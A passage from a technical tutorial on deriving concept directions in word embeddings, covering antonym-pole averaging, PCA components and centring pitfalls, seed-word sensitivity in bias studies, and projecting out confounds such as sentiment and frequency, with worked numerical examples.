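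Subtracting the vocabulary mean still has to come before scaling word vectors to length 1. Scaling first would shrink the part that all the vectors share more in long vectors than in short ones, so it would no longer cancel exactly when one pole is subtracted from the other.

### Three words at each pole

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested this method in *Semantic Projection* on GloVe vectors with 17 properties, including size, wealth and danger. They chose three words for each pole. For danger, these were "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" against "safe", "harmless" and "calm". They subtracted every word at one pole from every word at the other and averaged the nine differences. Each word appears in three of the nine, so the result is again the difference between the two centroids.

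They averaged the differences because single ones were far from parallel. The mean cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.533, an angle of about 58 degrees. The mean cosine between a difference for one property and the average for another was 0.095. The nine differences therefore seem to agree moderately well on a common direction, but they aren't independent measurements because they come from only six words. For example, dangerous–safe shares "dangerous" with two of the other eight differences and "safe" with two more.

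Differences that share words agree to some extent for that reason alone. If the six words have nothing in common except the shared part m, and their remainders are equally long and at right angles to each other, the expected cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight is 4/√88, or 0.43. Six unrelated words would thus get most of the way to 0.533. The figure of 0.095 is the wrong baseline because differences for separate properties normally have no words in common.

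Under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.533 means that the part common to all nine differences is only about 13% of the squared length of each. Two axes for the same property, each built from a separate set of six words, would have an expected cosine of about 0.32. This estimate is rough because seed words are more consistent for some properties than for others, but it suggests that three words per pole are too few for a stable direction.

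Such axes can still be useful for measurement. Grand and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the members of a category on a property, such as animals on danger, and compared the average ratings with the projections onto the axis. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. Results varied widely, with a correlation of 0.94 for first names by gender and −0.15 for cities by cost. The axes recovered some properties, including danger, in every category tested.

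They also repeated the test with one pole at a time. The average of the words for "more" of a property had a median correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, and the average of the words for "less" had a median of 0. The second pole therefore made a large difference, but part of the gain may come from removing m, whose projection varies between words for reasons unrelated to the property. The one-pole tests used plain averages of the three words, without subtracting a vocabulary mean. Comparing the two-pole axis with a centred centroid would show how much the antonyms add.

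### Longer lists from neighbours and thesauri

An antonym pair supplies only one word for each pole. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) took 732 antonym pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, and had crowdworkers confirm that the words were opposites. To make each axis less dependent on a single pair, it adds each word's nearest neighbours to its pole, averages each pole and subtracts one average from the other.

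They measured the effect on a sentiment axis in word2vec vectors, building one axis from each of the 100 possible pairs of ten positive and ten negative words. They judged each axis by the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50% by chance. The best pair, good–bad, reached 92.4%, and the worst, happy–evil, reached 67.2%. "Happy" and "evil" have opposite sentiment but are not antonyms, so their offset mixes happiness with morality. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word raised the average over all 100 pairs from 78.2% to 80.6% and the minimum to just over 71%.

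That gain is modest. Using all ten hand-picked words at each pole gave 92.2%, slightly above the results of three more complex methods on the same test. Using the words with the most extreme scores in two published sentiment lexicons gave only 77.8% and 67.5%. At least for sentiment, choosing nine more words by hand therefore works much better than looking up the neighbours of one word.

Neighbours are a poor source of seeds partly because antonyms can be neighbours. In the six-word example, the two nearest words to "dangerous" by raw cosine are "risky" and "safe", and the two nearest to "safe" are "secure" and "dangerous". If one adds both neighbours to each pole, "dangerous" and "safe" appear on both sides and cancel, leaving an axis that is a third of risky–secure. That happens to be the cleanest pair in the table, but in general the axis would depend on two words that nobody chose. Anyone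 who enlarges poles automatically should delete the words that occur at both.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans instead collected antonym pairs from five thesauri. They were tracing the meanings of social class in twentieth-century books, decade by decade, and included two historical thesauri because words such as "penurious" had gone out of use. They scaled the word vectors to length 1 and averaged the offsets of pairs such as rich–poor and priceless–worthless to get an axis for affluence. They built axes for gender, education, morality and other dimensions the same way. They report that an axis built from fewer pairs may be less robust, but that 10 pairs gave much the same results as 40.

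To check the axes, they asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, such as steak, on class, gender and race. They compared the ratings with projections in three static embeddings, two made with word2vec and one with GloVe. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.58 for class, 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.27 to 0.75 for race. They also used ratings from the 1950s, in which students had scored 349 words on 20 scales, and compared them with projections in an embedding of books from that decade. All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel and good–bad. Correlations tended to be lower for scales on which people gave most words similar ratings, such as rounded–angular, so a low correlation can result from little variation in the ratings rather than from an axis that points the wrong way.

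Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline have since used axes between antonyms on the embedding tables of language models. The validation figures above are for static embeddings only and may not apply to those tables.

### Antonyms that lie close together

*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compares thousands of antonym and synonym pairs in word2vec, GloVe, the input embeddings of the language model BERT, and two commercial embedding models from OpenAI. In the plotted distributions, which include both static and transformer embeddings, the cosines between antonyms look much like those between synonyms.

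For two vectors of length 1, the squared length of the offset is 2 minus twice their cosine, so pairs with similar cosines have offsets of similar length. If "dangerous" is about as close to "hazardous" as it is to "safe", then the offset between "dangerous" and "hazardous" is about as long as the offset between "dangerous" and "safe", even though the first two words barely differ in danger. Most of a single antonym offset must therefore be something other than the opposition. The estimate of 13% from the GloVe figures supports this. Much of what makes the two vectors similar cancels in the subtraction, so their closeness is not a problem in itself, but one pair is not enough to separate the concept from the noise.

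Luisto looked for a direction that marks antonymy in general and found no simple one. A linear classifier could not tell antonym pairs from synonym pairs by their difference vectors, with an accuracy of 47 to 52% when the test pairs shared no words with the training pairs. This is expected if the order within a pair is arbitrary, because dangerous minus safe and safe minus dangerous point in opposite directions, and no flat boundary through the origin can put both on the same side. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 64 to 85%.

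A danger axis is compatible with this result, because it requires dangerous–safe to be roughly parallel to deadly–harmless but doesn't require either to be parallel to rich–poor. The result does mean that an offset from one concept can't replace a missing offset in another.

### Words with a second meaning

A static vector or table row combines all the senses of a word. "Safe" can also mean a box for valuables and "secure" can also be a verb, so their offsets contain traces of those senses. If the other words in the list have no similar second sense, averaging reduces these traces like any other noise.

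The worst case is a pair whose words are opposites in an unintended sense as well as the intended one. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans point out that a black–white axis for race will also pick up associations with colour. Subtraction increases the colour part along with the racial part, because "black" and "white" are opposites in both senses. "Right" and "left" would cause the same problem in an axis for politics, as would "hard" and "soft" in an axis for difficulty.

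Adding pairs with different second senses reduces the problem, but few such pairs may be available. Converting the text of their book embedding to lower case reduced the pairs for race from seven to five, which they suggest as one explanation for the race direction's low correlation of 0.27 with the survey. A language model that keeps capitals may have separate rows for "Black" and "black". The capitalised row may be closer to the racial sense, though it also represents the colour when the word starts a sentence.

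### Concepts without an opposite

Many concepts, unlike danger, have no obvious opposite. *Anchoring race*, a study of race dimensions in word embeddings, notes that race involves contested meanings and less clear semantic oppositions than gender. Researchers have often chosen the words by intuition, and the study proposes statistical measures for evaluating the resulting categories. For race, the choice of a second pole is part of the axis's definition. An axis from "Asian" to "white" measures a different contrast from one between "Asian" and "Black", and neither is simply an axis for "Asian".

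For a concept with several alternatives, Stoltz and colleagues describe subtracting all the alternatives together. A direction for Christianity, for example, would be the centroid of Christian words minus the centroids for Islam, Judaism and other religions. Doing the same for each religion gives one direction per religion. They tried the method on the five senses in fastText vectors, with four or six seed words for each sense. The test words for each sense were the 80 that people had rated most strongly for it, excluding any seeds. The share of test words among the 30% of the vocabulary closest to the right direction ranged from 84.5% for touch to 100% for hearing and smell. These are good results, since random directions would have scored about 30%, but the threshold is generous and there was no comparison with plain centroids.

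They also describe a regression method that expresses a word vector as a combination of the differences between one reference centroid and each of the others. Each coefficient measures how close the word is to one alternative, holding its similarity to the others constant. This helps when the alternatives overlap, as taste and smell do.

If a concept has no set of alternatives either, the second pole can be a list of neutral words that resemble the seeds in frequency and part of speech. This is the same as centring with a matched reference set, described under the previous method. With the figures from the earlier noise calculation, subtracting the mean of ten neutral words from the mean of ten danger words gives a direction whose expected cosine with the concept is only 0.60, compared with 0.73 for perfect centring, because the neutral words add noise but no concept signal. Neutral words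 are easy to find in large numbers, so there is no reason to use only ten. With 1,000, the cosine rises to 0.72 because their noise almost averages out.

### Poles of unequal standing

Even real opposites may not be equally far from neutral. Writers tend to mention danger but leave safety unstated, so "harmless" may be closer to an ordinary adjective than "deadly" is. In social axes, one pole is often the default, so texts may call a woman a "female doctor" but a man just a "doctor". Words for the dominant group may also be more frequent or appear in more favourable contexts, in which case an axis between the groups also includes frequency and sentiment.

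Suppose the safe words contain the concept with the opposite sign and k times the strength it has in the danger words. The concept part of the difference is then 1 + k times as long as that of the danger words alone, while the noise variance is twice as large. Subtracting the safe words therefore improves on perfect centring only if (1 + k)² is greater than 2, which means k must be above about 0.41. Below that, a long neutral list is the better second pole. This calculation assumes that the lists are equally long and their words equally noisy. It also ignores the nuisance parts, which can shift the threshold either way.

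Lists of unequal length have a similar effect. The noise variance of a pooled difference is σ²/n + σ²/k, where k is again the number of words at the second pole. Twenty danger words and two safe words give 0.55σ², slightly more than the 0.50σ² from four words at each pole. Extra time is therefore better spent adding words to the shorter list.

Unequal poles also make the zero of the scale unreliable, so the sign of a score may not show whether a word is dangerous or safe. A raw word vector contains m, so its projection includes m · d, which is the same for every word and is zero only if d is at a right angle to m. This term doesn't change the ranking of the words, but it can push most of the vocabulary to one side of zero. Subtracting the average projection of a neutral reference list from each score restores a usable zero.

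The same reference list can show whether both poles contribute. One projects a few non-seed danger words and a few non-seed safe words onto the axis, then compares each group's average with the neutral words' average. If the danger average is far above the neutral average and the safe average is barely below it, the axis separates danger words from ordinary ones but is a poor measure of degrees of safety.

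## Taking the leading principal component

Averaging offsets works best when they point in roughly the same direction, but in the GloVe test by Grand and colleagues, the angle between one offset and the average of the others was typically about 58 degrees. Some researchers therefore use principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the mean with the leading principal component, the unit direction along which a set of vectors has the largest sum of squared projections. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used PCA to find a gender direction in word2vec vectors, and many later studies adopted its procedure.

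The leading principal component depends heavily on which vectors one includes and which mean one subtracts from them first. The same six example words can produce a component that is almost identical to a mean or one that is at a right angle to the concept.

### The computation

Let x₁ to xₙ be the input vectors, which may be seed words or offsets. For a unit direction v, the sum of squared projections is

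(x₁ · v)² + (x₂ · v)² + … + (xₙ · v)²

The v that maximises this sum is an eigenvector of the square matrix S whose entry in row j and column k is the sum, over all the inputs, of coordinate j times coordinate k. An eigenvector of S is a direction v that satisfies Sv = λv, which means that S can change its length but not its line. The eigenvalue λ equals the sum of squared projections onto v, so the leading component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁.

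The three offsets from the six-word example are (0, 4, −3, 0), (0, 4, −3, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Only the danger and sentiment coordinates are ever nonzero, so the distinct nonzero entries of S are 48 for danger with itself, −24 for danger with sentiment and 18 for sentiment with itself. The nonzero eigenvalues are 33 ± √801, or about 61.3 and 4.7. The leading component is (0, 0.87, −0.48, 0), and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.87.

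The eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of the inputs, which is 66 here. The leading component's share is 61.3/66, or 93%. Researchers call this share the explained variance, although it is strictly a share of variance only if the inputs are mean-centered first.

Rearranging Sv = λv shows how the component relates to a mean:

v = ((x₁ · v)x₁ + (x₂ · v)x₂ + … + (xₙ · v)xₙ) / λ₁

The component is therefore a weighted sum of the input vectors, with each vector weighted by its projection onto the component. Longer vectors and those closer to the dominant direction get more weight. In the example, dangerous–safe and deadly–harmless each get 37% of the weight and risky–secure gets 26%. The two longer offsets are the ones that contain sentiment, so the component does slightly worse than the plain mean of the offsets (0.87 against 0.89).

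### Seven inputs and seven components

The table applies the same computation to other inputs. The order of the coordinates is shared part, danger, sentiment, frequency.

| Input | Mean subtracted | Leading component | Share explained | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger words | none | (0.84, 0.43, −0.22, 0.25) | 76% | 0.43 |
| Danger words | vocabulary mean | (0, 0.49, −0.22, 0.84) | 57% | 0.49 |
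| Danger words | their own mean | (0, 0.19, −0.19, −0.96) | 87% | 0.19 |
| All six words | their joint mean | (0, 0.58, −0.35, −0.73) | 59% | 0.58 |
| Offsets | none | (0, 0.87, −0.48, 0) | 93% | 0.87 |
| Offsets | their own mean | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 100% | 0 |
| Re-paired offsets | none | (0, 0.81, −0.34, −0.48) | 58% | 0.81 |

If the mean is not subtracted, the leading principal component of the danger words points in nearly the same direction as their mean, (4, 2, −1, 1), with a cosine of 0.999 between the two. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes it as a folk theorem that the leading component of uncentred data almost coincides with the mean when the mean is long. PCA on raw seed words therefore takes more computation than averaging them but gives nearly the same direction. It also has the same fault as the raw centroid, since most of the direction is the part that all words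 share.

Subtracting the danger words' own mean, (4, 2, −1, 1), leaves (0, 0, 0, 3) for "dangerous", (0, 1, −1, −3) for "deadly" and (0, −1, 1, 0) for "risky". The leading component of these remainders is almost pure frequency. The subtraction removed the average amount of danger along with the shared part, so the component can only capture how the danger words differ from one another. After this kind of centring, the weights in the formula above sum to zero, so some seeds must count negatively. Here the component is roughly the rare word "deadly" minus the common word "dangerous".

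The same thing happens to the offsets. Their mean is (0, 4, −2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, −1, 0) twice and (0, 0, 2, 0) once. All three offsets contain the same amount of danger, so subtracting the mean removes it, and the leading component lies entirely along the sentiment dimension.

Subtracting the vocabulary mean keeps the average danger, but the component (0.49) is still much worse than the centred centroid (0.82). The frequency coordinates 4, −2 and 1 partly cancel in a mean but not in a sum of squares, so a nuisance that varies strongly in both directions can dominate the component even if its average is small. The row for all six words has the same problem. That variant needs no pairing, but its component reflects the variation in frequency within each pole as well as the difference between the poles.

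### Checking which mean the software subtracts

*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) defines the axes of PCA as eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is computed after subtracting the inputs' mean. Most PCA software subtracts the mean automatically. Someone who passes a list of offsets to such a function gets the result in the sixth row of the table, not the fifth, with no warning that centering has removed the concept.

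The algebra is short. If g is the mean of n inputs, the matrix for the centred inputs is

S_centred = S − n·ggᵀ

where ggᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is coordinate j of g times coordinate k of g. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out what follows if the leading component of the uncentred data lies along the mean. Centring then deletes that component, and each later one moves up a place. The danger words come close to this case. The second component of the raw vectors has a cosine of 0.99 with the first component of the centred ones.

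An easy way to keep the mean offset is to compute the eigenvectors of S without centring. Another is to enter each offset twice, once with each sign, so that the inputs have mean zero and automatic centring has no effect. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, write the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues in this second form.

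Stoltz and colleagues standardise each offset before the decomposition. Each offset is a column in their matrix, so standardising subtracts a third kind of mean, the average of that offset's own coordinates, and divides by their standard deviation. With hundreds of coordinates whose average is close to zero, this does little more than scale the offsets to equal length, and it leaves in place what they have in common. In the six-word example, scaling the offsets to length 1 raises the component's cosine with the concept from 0.87 to 0.90. Standardising each coordinate across the offsets instead would subtract the mean offset, and the concept with it.

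### What a high share of explained variance means

When a component explains a high share of the variance, the inputs vary mostly along one line, but that line may reflect a nuisance variable. The component with the highest share in the table, 100%, contains no danger. The component with a cosine of 0.19 explains 87%, a higher share than four of the five components closer to the concept.

The number of inputs also affects the share. The leading component of n vectors always explains at least 1/n of their total squared length, and at least 1/(n − 1) after one subtracts their own mean. For three centred words the minimum is therefore 50%, which makes 87% less impressive than it looks. For n offsets of equal length, with a cosine of ρ between any two of them, the share is

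(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

as long as ρ is positive. In this simple case the component has the same direction as the mean. The GloVe results of Grand and colleagues suggested a ρ of about 0.13 for offsets with no words in common, which gives the following values.

| Number of offsets | Share explained | Cosine of the component with what the offsets have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.77 |
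| 100 | 14% | 0.97 |

The share falls as the direction improves, so a low share from a long list is no reason to reject the direction. Shares from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

In a language model's embedding table, the shared part m can by itself make the leading component explain a high share of the vectors' squared length. The average cosine was estimated at 0.40 to 0.67 for the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with the standard optimiser. At those values, the leading component of ten random word vectors of similar length, left uncentred, would explain 46 to 70% of their squared length.

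### Pairing matters now

Changing which seed words are paired leaves the mean of the offsets unchanged but can change their leading component. Pairing "dangerous" with "harmless", "deadly" with "secure" and "risky" with "safe" gives the offsets (0, 3, −2, 6), (0, 6, −2, −3) and (0, 3, −2, −3). Their mean is still (0, 4, −2, 0), with a cosine of 0.89, but the leading component's cosine drops from 0.87 to 0.81.

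The original pairs matched words of equal frequency, so frequency cancelled within each pair. In the new pairs, it cancels only when all three offsets are summed. Frequency adds 54 to the total squared length of the offsets, raising it from 66 to 120. In the leading component, deadly–secure gets 59% of the weight, risky–safe gets 39% and dangerous–harmless gets only 2%, because its frequency difference is large and positive while those of the other two pairs are negative.

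Re-pairing can also raise the explained variance while making the direction worse. Take ten offsets of length 1 with a ρ of 0.13, whose leading component explains 22% of the variance. Suppose the new partners also differ in frequency, by +1 in five pairs and −1 in the other five. The total squared length doubles to about 20, and frequency accounts for 10 of it. The leading component now explains about 50% of the variance, but it points along frequency. The mean offset doesn't change because the frequency differences cancel.

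For this reason, matching partners by frequency, part of speech and inflection matters more for the component than for the mean. A researcher who can't find well-matched partners is better off with the pooled difference.

### Sign and eigenvalue gap

If v maximises the sum of squared projections, so does −v. PCA therefore finds a line but doesn't determine which end is danger, and the sign that the software returns is arbitrary. The sign can change between two runs or two models, so averaging components from several runs without first aligning their signs may cancel them out.

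The usual remedy is to flip the component if it points away from a reference vector. Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, uses the offset between two chosen end words as the reference. The mean of all the offsets is safer, because one odd pair can't determine the sign. Neither sign would help for the sentiment direction in the sixth row of the table, because that direction is at a right angle to the concept axis.

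One advantage of ignoring signs is that reversing a pair doesn't change the component. If somebody enters risky–secure as secure–risky, the mean of the three offsets becomes a third of (0, 4, −6, 0), and its cosine with the concept falls from 0.89 to 0.55. The component's cosine stays at 0.87, because a vector and its negative have the same squared projection. This is useful for antonym pairs from a thesaurus that doesn't record which word belongs to which pole.

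How stable the component is depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. Suppose that the inputs vary only along the concept and one nuisance direction, with sums of squares A and B and a sum of products C. The angle θ between the leading component and the concept then satisfies

tan 2θ = 2C / (A − B)

With A = 10, B = 4 and C = 1, the angle is 9 degrees and the cosine is 0.99. If B rises to 9, the angle grows to 32 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.85. At B = 11, the nuisance exceeds the concept and the cosine is 0.53. Changing one or two seeds can easily move B from 9 to 11, so when the top two components have similar variances, the leading one may change direction sharply after a slight change to the list.

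The example pairs behave this way. In the original pairing, the eigenvalues are 61.3 and 4.7, and leaving out any one pair gives a component with a cosine of 0.80 to 0.92. After re-pairing, the eigenvalues are 69.3 and 49.8, and leaving out deadly–secure lowers the cosine from 0.81 to 0.34 because the component then mostly follows frequency. The mean of the remaining two offsets still has a cosine of 0.77. Recomputing the component with each pair left out in turn takes very little time and reveals a problem that the explained variance may not show.

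### Ten gender pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John and daughter–son, from a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They first tested each pair on words that crowdworkers had listed as female or male by definition, classifying each word by which member of the pair was closer. Accuracy was 75% for Mary–John and 84 to 93% for the other nine. The pairs' offsets were still not parallel. The researchers give three reasons: pairs differ in the associations they carry, some words have other senses (one can "man" a station), and word counts in a finite corpus are noisy.

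Their description of the next step is inconsistent. One passage says that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. The formal algorithm instead subtracts from each word the mean of its own pair. According to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, the first description is a mistake and the original code centres within pairs. For a pair x and y with mean (x + y)/2, the result is

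x − (x + y)/2 = (x − y)/2 and y − (x + y)/2 = −(x − y)/2

Each pair contributes two vectors, plus and minus half its offset, so the leading component is the same as for uncentred offsets (the fifth row of the table). "Centring" in their method means removing what the two partners share, which leaves the gender difference in place. Anyone who followed the first description using software that centres automatically would have subtracted the average gender difference before computing the components.

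They report that a single component explains most of the variance in these vectors. Responsibly's *Demo* gives the figures for the same kind of embedding: 60.5% for the first component, 12.7% for the second and 9.9% for the third. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the shares for ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws, and found that they decline gradually. Random matrix theory predicts a first share of about 13% in that case, so the gender offsets clearly have something in common.

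Gender is probably an unusually favourable concept for this method. If the ten offsets were equally long, a first component that explains 60.5% would imply an average cosine of 0.56 between them, whereas the estimate for the properties that Grand and colleagues studied is 0.13. Responsibly stops with an error if the first component explains less than 50%, and ten equally long offsets reach that threshold only if their average cosine is at least 0.44. A danger direction would probably fail this check, although ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.13 still give a direction whose cosine with their common part is 0.77.

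In a newer test on GloVe, word2vec and fastText, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*) report that the first component of their gender offsets explains about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. They say they assume the offsets are centred across pairs, but their formula contains no subtraction. We can't tell from the 48% alone whether they subtracted the mean offset, but if they did, that figure describes differences among the gender pairs rather than the gender difference itself.

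### Shuffled pairs and published seed lists

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested how much such results depend on the seeds. They collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and trained word2vec embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two genres of book reviews. They trained 20 models per corpus, each on a resampled set of documents, to separate the effect of the seeds from chance.

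With the original gender pairs, the New York Times models had one dominant component. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled which words were paired, no component dominated, although the share of variance explained by each successive component still fell faster than for random words. The words at the two ends of the first component no longer divided clearly into female and male.

For social class, shuffling the pairs instead produced a first component that explained more of the variance. The pairs, such as richest–poorest, came from the study by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans. A plausible reason is that matched partners share their inflection and often their frequency, which then cancel, while shuffled partners differ in both. Antoniak and Mimno did not test this explanation, but it fits the arithmetic above, so a researcher who chose the pairing with the highest explained variance could end up with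 the wrong direction. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference, perhaps because names have no natural partners.

The code for *Bad Seeds* was not public, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, wrote their own and repeated the experiments. They found the same general pattern, including exceptional cases in which shuffled pairs explained more variance than ordered ones. After they shuffled the gender pairs, "she" and "his" were next to each other at the same end of the first component, and "her" appeared on the second. A likely reason is that the shuffled pairs included her–guy and daughter–he, so the offsets contained the step between pronoun and noun, in both directions, as well as the step from female to male. Shuffling would not have changed the mean of the offsets.

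*Bad Seeds* also shows that the choice of seed words affects means as well as components. Antoniak and Mimno took the difference between two lists' centroids as a direction and ranked the whole vocabulary along it. They measured how well the direction separated the lists by the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the Wikipedia models, one published pair of female and male lists, with words such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.909. Another, with words such as "countrywoman", "sororal" and "manservant", scored 0.375. A pair of lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.050, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

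They also compared several published lists of female seed words with an average vector for unpleasant words. The lists gave similar cosines in the models of romance reviews, but the cosines varied widely in the models of history and biography reviews. The replication found the same inconsistency. Two researchers measuring attitudes to women in the history and biography reviews could therefore reach different conclusions because they copied their seeds from different papers.

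In some corpora, lists with similar centroids tend to give a first component that explains less of the variance. For artificially generated lists in the Wikipedia models, the correlation between the cosine of the two centroids and the explained variance was −0.67. This would be expected if similar lists leave only a short mean difference, which is harder to distinguish from the noise in the individual offsets. Van der Togt and colleagues also found a negative relationship for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but almost none, or a slightly positive one, for the two sets of book reviews.

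Mirzaev and colleagues resampled the seed words to see how much the scores changed. Each score was the average absolute cosine between supposedly neutral words and the leading component. In GloVe embeddings of Reddit forums, the politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was not significant once they accounted for the choice of words (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference remained significant (p < 0.001).

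The number of dimensions affected the scores even more than the seed words did, and embeddings with more dimensions got lower scores. Mirzaev and colleagues attribute the lower scores to cosines generally shrinking as dimensions are added. For a random direction, the expected absolute cosine is about 0.046 in 300 dimensions and 0.024 in the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma-3-1B. A language model can therefore look less biased than word2vec on this score just because its vectors have more dimensions.

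### What the component is good for

These studies all used static embeddings, and none shows that the component is a better concept direction than the mean of the same offsets. Steering tests on language models compare the component and the mean more directly, but mostly with hidden states. For a single direction built from well-matched pairs, the two are often nearly the same. Their cosine is 0.999 in the original six-word pairing but 0.88 after re-pairing, which indicates that something other than the average difference is influencing the component.

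Stoltz and colleagues suggest using PCA to check whether one direction adequately summarises a set of offsets. To do so, one scales the offsets to length 1, computes the components without subtracting the mean offset, and compares the first component's share with that from the same number of random word pairs of similar frequency and part of speech. One direction is probably adequate if the first share is well above this baseline, the later shares are not, and the first component is close to the mean offset. If the first component is far from the mean, one can usually identify the nuisance responsible from the words at its two ends.

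By this standard the ten gender pairs have one strong component and possibly a weaker second one. The second component takes 12.7%, while the largest of nine random directions sharing the remaining 39.5% would take about 6%. Unequal offset lengths could explain some of the excess, so this alone doesn't establish a second dimension of gender. Kresin and colleagues found that removing any single component barely changed scores on a test based on average cosines between word lists. A dominant component in the offsets therefore doesn't imply that every association with gender lies along it.

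PCA can also find several directions when a concept has more than one part. Suppose each of ten danger offsets contains one unit of general danger, and that five also contain one unit of physical harm and the other five one unit of financial loss. In the coordinates (general, physical, financial), the offsets are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first component is proportional to (2, 1, 1) and explains 75% of the offsets' total squared length. The second is proportional to (0, 1, −1) and explains the other 25%. Subtracting the mean offset helps here because it removes what all ten share and leaves only the contrast between the two kinds of danger.

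The second component in this example is the difference between physical and financial danger, not a direction for either one. Components must be at right angles to one another, which real subtypes of a concept generally are not. To get a direction for each subtype, a researcher can use the second component to group the seeds and then average each group separately. For concepts with more than two categories, such as religion, Bolukbasi and colleagues allow sets of more than two words and subtract each set's mean. The researcher must also choose how many components to keep. Small gaps between eigenvalues make the individual components unstable, even when the plane or space they span together is stable.

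## Projecting out sentiment, frequency and part of speech

In the six-word example, subtracting the safe words from the danger words gave the direction (0, 4, −2, 0), which still contains sentiment. A researcher who knows the sentiment direction can remove it by projecting it out. The geometry is simple, but it is hard to estimate the sentiment direction without including some danger in it.

### One nuisance direction or several at once

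Let n be the nuisance direction, scaled to length 1. Projecting it out of a direction d subtracts the part of d that lies along n:

d′ = d − (d · n)n

In the example, n is (0, 0, 1, 0) and d · n is −2. Projecting n out of d gives (0, 4, 0, 0), and the cosine with the concept rises from 0.89 to 1.

Applying the formula once for each of two nuisance directions removes both only if the directions are at a right angle. The centred danger centroid, (0, 2, −1, 1), contains both sentiment and frequency. Suppose the sentiment direction is exactly (0, 0, 1, 0), but the frequency direction is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) because common words also tend to be more pleasant. Removing sentiment gives (0, 2, 0, 1). Removing frequency from that gives (0, 2, −0.48, 0.36), which contains sentiment again. The opposite order gives (0, 2, 0, 0.84), which contains frequency. Repeating both steps shrinks the remaining confound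 to 36% of its length each time, so it never reaches zero.

The joint formula removes everything in one step. With the nuisance directions as the columns of a matrix N, it is

d′ = d − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀd

Here Nᵀd lists the dot products of d with each nuisance direction, which are −1 and 0.2 in the example. The matrix NᵀN contains the dot products of the nuisance directions with one another. Multiplying Nᵀd by the inverse of this matrix corrects for their overlap and gives the coefficients −1.75 and 1.25. Subtracting −1.75 times the first direction and 1.25 times the second from d leaves (0, 2, 0, 0), as intended.

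The joint formula removes every combination of the directions in N, so including two estimates of the same property is risky. If one sentiment estimate is exact and another is (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0), which contains some safety, their difference is mostly danger. Together they span the whole danger–sentiment plane, so removing both leaves nothing of (0, 4, −2, 0). Averaging the two estimates and removing only the average is safer.

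### When to project

Projection is linear, so projecting the confounds out of each seed vector and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then projecting them out of the mean. The same is true of differences between poles.

Scaling vectors to length 1 before projecting gives a different result from scaling them afterwards, because projecting changes their lengths. In the earlier example, scaling the centred danger words gave "dangerous" 19% of the weight and "deadly" 21%. If one removes frequency before scaling, the weights become 26% and 16%. The final direction hardly changes here, and once frequency is removed, its cosine with the concept is 0.94 in either order. The order matters more for a seed whose vector is nearly all nuisance, because projecting first leaves a short, noisy remainder, which scaling then stretches to the same length as every other seed's vector.

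When using PCA, it also works better to project out a confound before computing the principal component than after. In the previous section's example, the leading component of ten offsets pointed along frequency because the partners were badly matched. Removing frequency from that component would leave almost nothing, but removing it from the ten offsets first and then computing the component recovers what the offsets have in common.

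When scoring words, projecting the confound out of either the direction or the word vectors gives the same dot products, since d′ · w = d · w′. The cosines differ because the projection also shortens the word vectors. Stoltz and colleagues call projecting a confound out of the whole vocabulary semantic rejection, and describe it as a kind of statistical control. For example, comparing an association between careers and politics before and after removing gender shows how much of it gender accounts for. They cite a study of social media posts that used the technique to separate medical from illicit uses of drugs such as fentanyl.

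### Estimating sentiment from good and bad words

The usual estimate of a sentiment direction is the mean embedding of some good words minus the mean embedding of some bad ones. The two sets must not differ in danger. "Delicious", "elegant" and "witty" against "bland", "ugly" and "tedious" would be reasonable, but "peaceful" against "cruel" would not, because cruelty is also a threat. Published sentiment lexicons contain many words for violence and illness, which one has to delete first.

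The next table removes different estimates of sentiment from (0, 4, −2, 0).

| Estimate removed | Result | Squared length lost | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4, −2, 0) | 0% | 0.89 |
| Exact, (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 sentiment and 0.6 unrelated noise | danger 4, sentiment −0.72, noise 0.96 | 13% | 0.96 |
| Bad words also dangerous, (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.6, 1.2, 0) | 80% | 0.80 |
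| Good words also dangerous, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 3.52, −2.64, 0) | 3% | 0.80 |
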